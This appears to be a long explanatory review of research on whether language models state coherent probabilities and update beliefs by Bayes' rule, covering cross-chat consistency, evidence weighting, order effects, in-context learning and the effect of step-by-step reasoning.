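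Longer reasoning did not make the answers more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 used the fewest reasoning tokens (word fragments written before the answer), and DeepSeek V4-Pro used more than 30 times as many. Comparing models is weak evidence, though, because they differ in many other ways, and Potash ran Grok at a low effort setting and GLM and DeepSeek at a high one. It is better to compare each model's answers across the three wordings of the same problem. Models were neither more nor less coherent on the wordings where they reasoned longer, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.13 and every interval including zero. All the models were reasoning, so these results don't show what happens when reasoning is switched off, which Filbry and colleagues examined in their experiments on updating.

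### Does incoherence reveal wrong answers?

In each of the seven models Potash tested, larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Direct answers with a gap above 0.5 had two to five times the average error of those with a gap of 0.1 or less. A user can calculate the gap without knowing the right answer, so it could help identify answers that are likely to be wrong.

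Part of the relationship is mechanical. If the direct and the combined answer are far apart, they can't both be close to the truth:

gap ≤ error of direct answer + error of combined answer

In the supplier example, the gap is 0.47, so one of the two answers must be wrong by at least 0.23, whatever the true probability is. A small gap doesn't guarantee accurate answers, because both can be wrong in the same way. GPT-6.1 Sol had an average gap of 0.08 but an average error of 0.34. Some of that error comes from how the verbal problems were scored, since their correct answers depend on the hidden number behind a word such as "usually".

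A large gap between the two answers also doesn't show which one to trust. When they differed by more than 0.5, the combined answer was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Across all problems, the combined answer was closer in 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model.

Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, found a case where combining answers often works better than asking directly. They repeatedly divided a population into two smaller groups, asked models about each group and averaged the answers, weighted by group size. If 40% of a population is young, and a model estimates that 60% of young people and 30% of the rest support a policy, its estimate of overall support should be 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 42%. Frontier models' direct answers often didn't match the combined estimates, which were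 often closer to data from real people. Wolf and colleagues call this pattern the macro fallacy. They infer that the models have information about the smaller groups but don't reliably use it when asked about the whole population.

This result may differ from Potash's because the model draws on different sources of information. It can have learned a good deal about young or rural voters in training, but in Potash's problems it must work out every piece from records in the prompt, so each extra question adds a chance for error. Combining many answers also averages out some of their noise. Showing that dividing the population itself helps would require comparing the combined estimate with the average of an equal number of direct answers.

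*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) tested two text classifiers, Jev and Laya, which are not chat models but also return probabilities. Each sorted requests into specific categories, either directly or in two steps, starting with a broad category. On a set of 1,000 customer requests, Jev was right 91% of the time with the direct question and Laya 23%. Using two steps and combining the probabilities lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3.

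### Do stated probabilities match choices?

Coherence can also mean that a model's probabilities fit what it does. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* asks a model in one chat for the probability that a patient has a condition. In a separate chat, it asks the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Unlike *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, it sets no minimum probability for acting, and it makes no assumption about how a model weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm.

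The main test checks whether a model's choices contain information about the outcome that its stated probabilities don't. Suppose a model gives every patient in two groups a 40% probability of heart disease but diagnoses the disease in only one group. If the diagnosed patients turn out to be ill more often, the diagnoses contained information missing from the stated probability. If a model is rational and reports its beliefs truthfully, its choices should not help predict the outcome once its probabilities are known.

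The experiment had four tasks, on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children, with 200 cases each. GPT-5 (at minimal and high reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout failed the test on all four. The failures were small for the stronger models. Using a model's choice along with its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 5% for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 at high reasoning, 6% for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The interval around the average included zero for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning.

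These failures could occur even if a model has no knowledge beyond what it reports. If the stated probability varies at random from chat to chat, the choice adds information because it is a second reading of the same underlying estimate. Rounding to the nearest 5% or 10% would have a similar effect. Passing the test would also be weak evidence about belief, since a model that deliberately misreported its probabilities could still pass.

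A second test was whether the choices shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and clearly did not in only one, Llama 4 Scout on the fever task.

The researchers also checked the same models against the law of total probability, by withholding one fact about the patient and then supplying each possible value. The language models were generally less coherent than a statistical model the researchers had trained on the true rates, and no language model was consistently the best. Models whose choices matched their probabilities well did not necessarily give probabilities that were consistent with one another.

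### Are there more coherent probabilities inside the model?

If the probabilities a model states are noisy, its internal activity might contain better ones. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) looked for them in Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, using questions about dice. They took the embedding of each question, a long list of numbers that the model computes just before choosing its next word.

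Zhu and colleagues trained a second network to compress each embedding into 10 numbers and then rebuild it. They also trained it to produce the embedding of the opposite question, such as "a number other than 5" instead of "a 5", after they reversed the sign of the first number. Log-odds change sign in the same way, from −1.61 for rolling a 5 to +1.61 for rolling anything else. The first number therefore came to behave like log-odds, even though the training included no correct probabilities. Zhu and colleagues then converted this number into a probability.

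On 480 new questions, the sum of Gemma 2 9B's stated probabilities for an event and its opposite differed from 100% by an average of 13.7 percentage points. The sum of the recovered probabilities differed by an average of 3.8 points. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model may lose information when it puts a probability into words.

The paper's own comparisons make that conclusion doubtful. Dividing each stated probability by the total for its pair, so that 60% and 50% become 55% and 45%, reduced the miss to 0.2 points without using the model's internals. The recovered probabilities were also no more accurate than the stated ones. Coherence alone is easy to achieve, since a model that answered 50% to every question in this test would score perfectly on coherence. Letting Gemma 2 9B see both questions together and reason before answering improved both coherence and accuracy, so a prompt that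 asked only for an intuitive number partly caused the poor initial results.

### Should separate chats meet one standard?

One can reasonably argue that a model's answers shouldn't be expected to be coherent across chats. A Dutch book requires one agent that accepts all the bets, and a model in a new chat has no record of its earlier answers. Its answers are also partly random. Filbry and colleagues cite the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who argued in 2024 that a system can't be ideally rational if it produces its stated probabilities by sampling.

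Separate questions may also differ in meaning. Given the request "can you help me pay my electricity bill", Jev assigned a probability of 100% to the correct specific category, paying bills. When asked for the broad category, it chose "utility", although the dataset files bill payment under banking. Combining the answers therefore gave bill payment a probability of zero. The answers conflict under the dataset's categories, but "utility" is a sensible word for an electricity bill. Joy therefore claims only that such answers are incompatible in practice, not that the system has inconsistent beliefs.

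The case for holding separate chats to a common standard is stronger when the prompts are clearly worded. Two chats with the same model start from the same training, and if their prompts contain the same facts, they also have the same evidence, unlike two people with different knowledge. Any difference between their answers must then come from phrasing or chance, and neither is evidence about Taiwan or a textile plant. Software also often splits a problem into separate calls to the model and combines the results, so its conclusions depend on those results being compatible, whether or not the model counts as a single agent.

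A fair compromise is to allow for random variation by applying the standard to a model's average answers. This works exactly for simple rules. For example, if the probabilities of an event and its opposite would add up to 100% within each chat, their averages across chats also add up to 100%.

Averaging across chats is more of a problem for the law of total probability, because the law multiplies answers together. Suppose half of all chats would take an optimistic view of the supplier, with an 80% chance that it is reliable, a 90% chance of on-time delivery if it is, and a 50% chance if it isn't. The other half would take a pessimistic view, with 40%, 70% and 50% for the same three probabilities. Each view is coherent, and the direct answers for on-time delivery would be 82% and 58%, which average 70%. But the other three answers average 60%, 80% and 50%, which combine to give 68%. So a persistent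 gap can appear even if no single chat would contradict itself.

This effect probably explains little of what Potash found. In the example, the direct answers differ by 24 percentage points, but the gap is only about 0.09 in log-odds. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers varied far less than those in the example, so this effect should give it a much smaller gap. Claude Haiku 5.5's answers may have varied as much as those in the example, but its persistent gap was 0.35.

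## Do they move by the right amount as evidence accumulates?

Language models usually move in the right direction as evidence accumulates, but often by the wrong amount. In tests from 2025 and 2026, small models mostly moved too little and larger ones often moved too far. The order of the evidence also affected their answers when it shouldn't have. Most of these tests used open-weight models from 2024 with no reasoning mode, so they are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

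### Twelve draws from a bag

In Edwards's colored-chip problem, one bag is 70% red and the other is 30% red. If each chip goes back before the next draw, the correct update is to multiply the odds of the mostly red bag by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, after each red chip and divide them by the same number after each blue one.

Each chip therefore moves the log-odds by 0.85, up for red and down for blue. Successive red chips add fewer percentage points: the first raises the probability from 50% to 70%, and the next three raise it to 84%, 93% and 97%. After eight red chips and four blue, the blue chips cancel four of the red ones, so the probability is 97% whatever the order.

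The table shows what happens when someone weighs the same twelve chips differently.

| Way of updating | Eight red, then four blue | Four blue, then eight red |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 97% | 97% |
| Evidence weight of 0.5 (under-updating) | 84% | 84% |
| Evidence weight of 1.5 (over-updating) | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Each draw takes 10% off the weight of all earlier draws | 56% | 97% |
| Each draw counts 10% less than the one before it | 97% | 56% |

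In the last two rows, the person's answer is almost exactly right in one order and far off in the other. A tester who tries only one order could miss the error.

### The size of the steps

Imran and colleagues compared how far models moved with how far their own probabilities implied they should move. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used pairs of possibilities, c1 and c2, and a piece of evidence, x:

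expected update = ln [P(x|c1) / P(x|c2)]

observed update = ln [P(c1|x) / P(c2|x)] − ln [P(c1) / P(c2)]

Under Bayes' rule, the observed update equals the expected update. In one example, the evidence is a speaker's remark about preferring to read social observers. The observed update is how much the remark shifts the model toward "Jane Austen" over "William Shakespeare" as the ending of "My favourite author is". The expected update is calculated from the probability the model gives the remark after each name. All the probabilities are the model's own next-word scores, so the comparison tests whether they are consistent with each other.

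The Bayesian coherence coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed updates. Across 6,460 comparisons, it ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model in the published table to 0.74 for a Qwen2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters. It correlated strongly with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.91). All the models Imran and colleagues tested were trained only to predict text, and none was larger than that Qwen model.

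A model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a correlation of 1, so the size of the updates is measured by the slope of the relationship, which plays the role of the evidence weight. The slope ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 in the published table, while the correct value is 1. About a quarter of the best models' updates also went in the wrong direction, judged by the models' own likelihoods.

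The models probably moved more than the low slopes suggest. Random error in the expected updates pulls a regression slope toward zero, and the probability of a whole phrase depends on its wording as well as its meaning. Imran and colleagues found lower slopes when the evidence was a less probable string of words, but they did not determine why.

Larger models can also move too far. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, adapted the chip experiments for seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one task, a model saw 100 flips of a coin, one per turn, and predicted the next flip after each partial sequence. If every possible bias of the coin is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads is

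(1 + heads so far) / (2 + flips so far)

After eight heads in 12 flips, the Bayesian estimate of the chance of heads is 9/14, or 64%. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%. The larger ones distinguished the coins better, but they often went too far toward 0% or 100%.

Some of this overconfidence may come from how the question was asked, as in the sentence-completion test about Sam's anxiety. Samanta and colleagues asked the models to predict the next flip and measured the probability of each reply, so even a perfect reasoner could put 100% on heads for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. Asking for the percentage chance of heads would show whether the larger models misjudge the coin or just give their best guess.

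*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that reasoning models overreact to evidence. Its method compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls, which doesn't require knowing the likelihoods. For a Bayesian, the two should be equal on average. Suppose the first chip is red, which puts a correct updater at 70%. The next chip has a 58% chance of being red, which would raise the estimate to 84%, and a 42% chance of being blue, which would return it to 50%. The squared change averages 0.029, and uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), also falls by an average of 0.029. Someone who gives the evidence twice its proper weight is already at 84% and will go to 97% or back to 50%. Their squared change averages 0.059, but their uncertainty falls by an average of only 0.008.

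The reasoning models' beliefs moved too much by this standard, mostly at the first step, when they went from relying on prior knowledge to relying on data. Later updates were closer to the right size. The measure doesn't distinguish between giving the new data too much weight and giving the prior too little, because both cause excess movement. In Ilanyan and Jain's poker experiment, the size of Llama-3.1-70B's updates didn't match the strength of the evidence.

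### Forgetting and order

A model can update by the right amount on each piece of evidence and still end up wrong if it forgets earlier evidence. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested this on small open models, mostly from 2024, in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. Before seeing any flips, every model favored heads. Models without instruction tuning gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias. Showing the models flips worked better than stating the bias. Llama 3.1 8B's predictions improved noticeably after three flips, though they still did not fully match the true bias after 100.

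Gupta and colleagues then showed the models 50 flips from a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, followed by 50 from one that does so 25% of the time. They fitted the models' predictions with a running count of heads and a running count of tails. At each flip, both counts are multiplied by a number γ, and the side that came up gains one:

heads count ← γ × heads count + 1 if the flip is heads

tails count ← γ × tails count + 1 if the flip is tails

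The predicted probability of heads is the heads count divided by the total count. With γ = 1, this is Bayes' rule for a coin whose bias never changes. With a lower γ, older flips count for less, and the total cannot settle above 1/(1 − γ). The best-fitting γ was 0.91 for the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, which is equivalent to a memory of about 11 flips. It was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B (about eight flips) and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version (about two).

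Gupta and colleagues conclude that the deviations from Bayes' rule come mainly from poor priors and that the updates are broadly sound. That is plausible for the first few flips but hard to accept for later ones, given their own fit. With a γ of 0.88, the prior keeps only 2% of its original weight after 30 flips, so it can no longer be the main source of error. A memory of two flips is also much too short for estimating a fixed bias, because the estimate jumps with every flip.

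Forgetting can be correct, though. A Bayesian who thought the coin might have changed would also discount old flips, and the coin in this experiment did change. Showing the models a long run of flips from one coin, and telling them that the coin never changes, would be a fairer test of whether they forget too much.

In longer interactions, models can also misweight new observations. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play games against opponents with hidden traits. Suppose one type of opponent plays action A 80% of the time and another type 40%. Seeing A should double the odds of the first type, an increase of 0.69 in log-odds, whether it happens in the first round or the fifteenth.

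The researchers asked the model for its beliefs about the opponent's type, and also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read those beliefs from the model's internal activity. In early rounds, the internal estimates followed Bayes' rule considerably more closely than the stated ones. Both became less coherent as play went on. The coherence coefficient for the internal estimates fell below half its starting value by round 10 in repeated two-action games, and by turn 3 in a poker game and a word game. In Llama 3.1 70B, the internal updates were about the right size at first but too small later.

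Every prompt contained the full history, so missing information can't explain the decline. In Llama 3.1 70B, the opponent's first and most recent actions were the easiest to recover from the model's internal activity, and those in the middle were the hardest. This suggests that the middle of the history had less influence but doesn't prove it, because a model may store information it never uses.

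The probe's estimate may not be the model's own belief. The researchers trained the probe on the correct answers, so it finds the best estimate that a simple formula can extract from the model's activations. Llama 3.1 70B evidently didn't make full use of the information there. Its choices achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play, and choosing the best response to the probe's estimate would have closed 96% of the remaining gap.

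The order of evidence also affects the judgments of newer and larger models. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, split transcripts of historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, into pieces of evidence. They showed the evidence in three rounds to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and four open models. One order started with the evidence most favorable to the prosecution, and the other was its reverse.

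When told to follow Bayes' rule, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases after the first round if the evidence came in the prosecution's order, and in 22% if it came in the defense's. The model had seen different evidence in each order by then, so this gap is not an error. Only a gap after the third round, when both orders have revealed all the evidence, breaks Bayes' rule. Cheng and colleagues report that all the models remained sensitive to order even when told to follow Bayes' rule, which they interpret as giving too much weight to early evidence. They also cite a sharp fall in convictions when weaker evidence followed strong evidence. This second point is doubtful, because a Bayesian should become less sure of guilt whenever the later evidence favors the defendant.

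In the same experiment, prompts changed how far a model moved. When Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-5 a version of the weighted formula with an evidence weight above 1, first-round convictions in the defense's order rose from 22% to 40%. When they told it to mix the Bayesian answer with a fixed reference belief, convictions in the prosecution's order fell from 87% to 26%. A model can therefore be capable of updates that it doesn't make by default, though Llama 3.1 8B followed such instructions much less reliably.

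Receiving evidence through conversation rather than as a list can affect a model's judgment, even when the order is fixed. In another *BayesBench* task, models judged who was at fault in 100 disputes from Reddit. They gave a lower probability that the poster was to blame when they talked with a simulated version of the poster than when they read the facts as a neutral list. Larger models mostly corrected this as more facts emerged, while smaller ones tended to stay on the poster's side. One possible reason is that a model's own sympathetic replies remain in the conversation and influence its next judgment. In a similar medical task, five of the seven models gave the correct urgency level a final probability 5 to 17 percentage points lower when they talked with a simulated patient who reported symptoms accurately.

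### Evidence of unequal quality

The chips are all equally informative, but real evidence often comes from sources of different quality. If two measurements have independent errors, the best weighted average gives each a weight in proportion to one divided by its variance:

weight on text = (1/σ²_text) / (1/σ²_text + 1/σ²_image)

Suppose a written description gives a distance with an error variance of 1, and a picture gives the same distance with an error variance of 4. The text should get 80% of the weight, and the combined estimate then has a variance of 0.8, lower than that of either source. With equal weights, the variance would be 1.25, which is worse than using the text alone.

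Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, tested this on nine models, using a different benchmark also called BayesBench. The models estimated positions, line lengths and distances from text, from images and from both. GPT-5 Mini, at its lowest reasoning level, judged distances through a maze almost perfectly from text. When it also had the image, which it read much less accurately, it gave the image too much weight.

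Llama-4 Maverick did better than the formula. This is possible because the formula only averages a model's separate answers to each source, while a model that sees both sources can use details that neither answer contains. Most of the better models also shifted weight in the right direction when conditions changed, for example by relying less on an image after the researchers blurred it. A misleading range of earlier values in the prompt made errors larger, but it would also mislead a Bayesian who trusted the prompt.

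### From a hidden cause to a prediction

People often update a belief in order to predict something else. A doctor, for example, infers a disease to predict how a patient will respond to treatment. In *BayesBench*, models saw 50 movie ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types. The prompt gave each type's average ratings but not the movies' titles or genres. The models estimated the user's type and predicted how the user would rate another movie.

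Samanta and colleagues measured how far both answers were from the Bayesian ones, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 100 for distributions with no overlap.

| Model | Distance for user type | Distance for predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61 | 28 |
| Qwen 3B | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen 7B | 56 | 50 |
| Llama 8B | 62 | 40 |
| Qwen 14B | 51 | 57 |
| Qwen 32B | 47 | 66 |
| Llama 70B | 45 | 53 |

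The larger models were better at identifying the user but worse at predicting the distribution of ratings. Samanta and colleagues conclude that models don't reliably use what they infer. The table doesn't prove this, because the distance penalizes a confident best guess. If the correct distribution gives four stars a probability of 40% and a model gives it 100%, the distance is 60, even though four stars may be the best single prediction. The Bayesian reference also used each type's full distribution of ratings, while the models were given only averages, so even a perfect reasoner in their place would have fallen somewhat short of the reference.

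Telling the models to assume the type they had inferred was most likely improved some of their rating predictions. This is better evidence for the researchers' conclusion, because that instruction contained only what the models had already inferred.

### Is learning from a prompt a form of Bayesian inference?

A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. Xie, Raghunathan, Liang and Ma (2022), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the model treats the examples as evidence about which task it faces. Each document in its training data has some hidden theme, and predicting the next word well requires inferring that theme from the words so far. The ideal prediction averages over the possible themes:

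P(next word | text) = sum over themes of P(next word | theme, text) × P(theme | text)

Suppose a model trains only on sequences of chips, each drawn with replacement from one of two equally likely bags, one 70% red and the other 30% red. After one red chip, the posterior probability of the mostly red bag is 70%, so the chance of another red chip is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. A model that gives any other number will predict its training data less well, so training pushes it toward the Bayesian answer even though nobody has taught it Bayes' rule.

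This argument describes the best possible predictor, and real models may fall short of it. The theory has two testable consequences. Under exchangeability, shuffling draws from the same bag should not affect the prediction. Under the martingale property, the current prediction should equal the average of the possible next predictions, weighted by their probabilities. For example, after one red chip, the predicted chance of drawing red is 58%. It will rise to 64% if the next chip is red and fall to 50% if it is blue, and the weighted average, 0.58 × 64% + 0.42 × 50%, is also 58%.

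Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the second property by having models continue sequences of data and checking whether their predictions drifted. With coin flips, most models passed when the continuations were short, although GPT-4 failed for two of the coin biases, but the models deviated significantly when the continuations were longer. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues conclude that these models are not Bayesian. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) tracks the same kind of drift using the models' full next-word probabilities, because an effect of sampling can look like a change in belief when a test uses only sampled words.

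Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the order of examples changes the predictions, but argue that the cost is often small. They measure the cost by how much probability a model loses on what actually comes next, compared with a Bayesian. For any set of orderings, they prove that

average loss from one ordering = loss from the averaged prediction + cost of using only one ordering

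The last term is never negative. Suppose the Bayesian answer is 70%, and a model says 80% with the examples in one order and 60% in the other. The average of the two predictions is 70%, so it loses nothing. Using only one order loses 0.036 bits per prediction, averaged across the two orders.

After 256 random binary symbols, the measured loss was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for Qwen2.5-14B. A predictor loses 0.020 bits by answering 62% when the correct probability is 70%. With so many symbols, simple counting gives almost the same prediction as Bayes' rule, so this result alone can't distinguish the two. They differ more in small samples. After four identical symbols, for example, counting gives the other symbol a probability of zero, while Bayes' rule still gives it some chance. In samples of four, both models' predictions, averaged over orderings, were closer to those of Bayes'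 rule than to those of counting.

Chlon and colleagues also traced the order sensitivity to how models encode each word's position. When they trained small models without position information, the effect disappeared. Language models can't simply drop this information, because word order carries meaning.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than about what "Bayesian" should mean. The failures found by Falck and colleagues show that models are not Bayesian in the sense of having a fixed prior and updating it exactly. If the word only means that a model predicts almost as well as a Bayesian would, the answer depends on the task. The theorem about orderings doesn't help answer this because it holds for any predictor, good or bad.

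Relying on one ordering also hurts some models more than others. On questions with 3 to 60 passages of evidence, averaging over orderings typically raised the probability of the correct answer by 11% per token for Qwen2.5-7B, but only 1% for Llama 3.1 8B. A user who pastes passages into a prompt sees the result of only one order, so errors that averaging would cancel out remain.

### When exact updating makes predictions worse

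A model can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still predict badly if its likelihoods are wrong. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026), a study Apple published in May, found that this matters in practice. The study treats a model as a rule that turns a prior and some evidence into a new belief, and measures how far that belief deviates from the one Bayes' rule would give. This deviation, called the information processing gap, measures coherence, as does the coefficient that Imran and colleagues used.

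Chen and colleagues compared several ways for a model to incorporate evidence into its beliefs. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, and others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often led to better results on the final task than exact Bayesian calculation did. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong, so updating optimally under those assumptions gives worse results. They suggest using the gap between the two kinds of update to find faults in larger systems that rely on a model's inferences.

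For example, suppose someone believes that the bags hold 70% and 30% red chips, when they really hold 55% and 45%. After eight red chips and four blue, exact updating on the false belief still gives a 97% probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag. The true likelihood ratio is (0.55/0.45)^4, or 2.2, so the correct answer is 69%. Someone with the same false belief who updates far too little, with an evidence weight of 0.25, answers 70%, which is nearly correct.

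Errors of this kind grow as evidence accumulates. If each of 12 likelihood ratios is 1.5 times too large, the final odds are about 130 times too large. Treating related evidence as independent has a similar effect. If five news articles all repeat one source, and that source's report triples the odds that a claim is true, the correct probability starting from even odds is 75%. Counting the articles as five independent pieces of evidence instead gives odds of 243 to 1, or 99.6%.

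Besides wrong likelihoods, another possible reason for the heuristic's success is that a direct answer can draw on everything in the prompt, while an exact calculation uses only the few probabilities the model has stated, each with its own random error. Potash's results fit this explanation, since answers that combined several of a model's estimates were closer to the truth than its direct answers in fewer than half of cases.

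A low slope in the experiment by Imran and colleagues is not necessarily a fault, because a model that overrates its evidence may predict better by updating less than its own likelihoods imply. This helps only when the evidence is weaker than the model assumes. If the bags do hold 70% and 30% red chips, the same evidence weight of 0.25 still gives 70%, but the correct answer is 97%.

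## Does reasoning step by step improve the probabilities?

Step-by-step reasoning makes the arithmetic of an update much more accurate, but there is little evidence that it improves the estimates used in that arithmetic. In tests from 2026 that specified how strong the evidence was, models did far better with more reasoning. On forecasting questions, where a model has to estimate the strength of the evidence itself, models from 2024 made worse forecasts when told to apply Bayes' rule.

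In the screening problem, a model only has to combine the figures it is given, but to assess a real patient or forecast an election, it must first come up with the figures itself.

### When the problem states the probabilities

In October 2026, Filbry and colleagues tested updating with two guessing games. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, a game they designed, the model has to identify one of eight fictional proteins. The prompt gives each protein's prior probability and the mean and variance of the bell curve for each of its attributes. The model chooses experiments that measure the attributes, and after each result it gives every protein a new probability. Each world has new names and random numbers, so the model can't remember the answers from training.

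A smaller example has four proteins, all equally likely at the start, and a measurement of −1.47. Under the stated curves, that value is 29 times as probable for the protein Xylocorein as for Nebulase, and practically impossible for the other two. The correct probability of Xylocorein is therefore 29/30, or 97%. Gemma 4 31B, a 2026 model, answered 64% with reasoning off and 97% with reasoning on. With reasoning off, the model still identified the most probable protein, but its answer of 64% corresponds to an evidence weight of only about 0.17.

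Filbry and colleagues measured the distance between a model's posterior and the correct one with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over hypotheses of correct probability × ln(correct probability / model's probability)

The divergence is 0 when the model's answer matches the correct probabilities and about 0.32 for Gemma's answer of 64%. It is much larger when a model rules out a hypothesis that is still possible than when it keeps one that should be ruled out. If the correct probabilities for two hypotheses are 90% and 10%, answering 100% and 0% gives a divergence of about 1.06, because Filbry and colleagues treat a zero as one in a million. Answering 90% and 10% when the correct probabilities are 100% and 0% gives only 0.11. Filbry and colleagues chose this measure because a scientist who wrongly discards a hypothesis may never return to it.

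The other game is 20 Questions, in which the model identifies an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. The model proposes the candidates itself, and after each answer it estimates how likely each animal is to fit all the answers so far. The researchers compare these estimates with the model's judgments about single answers, which tests whether the model is coherent but not whether it is accurate. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that a duck swims and 30% that it eats fish, and 95% for each statement about an otter. If both answers are yes, the probabilities of the duck and the otter should be in the ratio 0.27 to 0.90, or 23% and 77%.

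With reasoning off, all five models tested drifted far from the Bayesian posterior within a few steps of both games. Two of the models were from 2024 (Qwen2.5-32B and Phi-4) and three from 2026 (Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.6 35B). Each model's average probability for the true animal or protein fell more than 30 percentage points below that of a Bayesian agent. The paper calls this a loss of "at least 30%", but the figure is a difference between two probabilities, so if the Bayesian agent reached 90%, the model would have been below 60%. The Bayesian agent also chose its own questions and experiments, so the gap reflects the models' worse choices of what to ask or test as well as their worse updating.

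The three 2026 models also have a reasoning mode. With reasoning on, their divergence in the protein game stayed close to zero however many experiments they ran, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the Bayesian agent. All three also improved substantially at 20 Questions. Gemma 4 31B was again the best, staying mostly consistent for up to 10 questions.

The remaining errors in the protein game were arithmetic mistakes and cases where a model ran out of tokens before finishing. Models also spent thousands of tokens rechecking correct answers, which fits Potash's finding that longer reasoning was not associated with more coherent answers.

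These results probably exaggerate how much a reasoning mode helps in ordinary use. With reasoning off, the models had to give their probabilities immediately, which meant finding the height of a bell curve without writing out any steps. Most people couldn't do that either. In ordinary use, a chat model without a reasoning mode can still write out its steps, as GPT-4o apparently did when Li and Rui changed "indicate" to "compute".

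The comparison in 20 Questions has two further problems. Filbry and colleagues used next-word probabilities for "yes" and "no" when reasoning was off but asked for a stated number when it was on, so the measurement changed along with the reasoning. Their Bayesian calculation also treats a model's doubts about separate answers as independent. If a model is 70% sure that a duck counts as aquatic, a second question that means nearly the same thing should leave it about 70% sure, but the calculation multiplies the two probabilities and gets 49%. The protein game avoids both problems, but it is limited because its simple version has an exact formula. In a harder version without one, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed to run code.

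### Reading the evidence and choosing it

Reasoning seems to help models more with interpreting evidence than with deciding what evidence to collect. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) used a game to separate these skills. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. A player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased button. Some buttons are unavailable in some rounds, and only the final answer earns points.

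Each button starts with a 25% probability of being the biased one. A red result multiplies the pressed button's odds by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, raising its probability to 37.5%. A green result multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, lowering it to about 6%. The best strategy is to always press the available button most likely to be biased. A player who does this and updates perfectly finds the biased button in 67.8% of games. The 46 people who completed the experiment succeeded about 61% of the time, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well as they did.

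To locate the errors, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have succeeded with the results each player collected. If a model succeeded in 50% of games but a perfect reasoner would have succeeded in 60% with the same results, the model lost 10 points by misinterpreting those results and another 7.8 points by pressing the wrong buttons.

Eight models played at both low and high reasoning effort. On average, high effort reduced the loss from misinterpreting results by 10.9 points, but the loss from pressing the wrong buttons by only 3.0 points. Several models at high effort interpreted results at least as well as people, but every model was worse than people at choosing buttons. That difference was statistically significant for all but one model.

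The models reasoned at length about which buttons to press. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens when choosing what to press and 2,000 to 5,000 when giving its final answer. The models may have had more to gain from interpreting the results better than from choosing buttons better, because a player who presses buttons at random still collects useful results, while one who names a button at random is right only 25% of the time.

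Reasoning also reduced memory errors. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b relied too heavily on early results and Gemini 2.5 Flash on recent ones. At high effort, both weighted the results more evenly. After 15 rounds, the button that GPT-5 named had a correct posterior probability averaging 52% without extended reasoning and 80% with it.

However, the game can't show whether the updates were the right size, because a player only has to name the most probable button. All four buttons start out equally likely, so a model that updated half as much as it should after every result would still name the same button as one that updated correctly.

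### Do models talk themselves into their first impressions?

It is harder to tell whether reasoning improves a judgment when nobody knows the correct probability, but researchers can compare models with people. For *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), Kamath, Madathil and colleagues wrote 210 inferences that were likely but not certain given a premise, and had 25 to 30 people rate the likelihood of each. Eight reasoning models consistently failed to reproduce the spread of the human ratings. This only shows that the models differ from people, who could also be wrong.

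Another option is to test the reasoning against the martingale property, under which a Bayesian's current probability equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, so the starting probability can't predict whether it will rise or fall on average.

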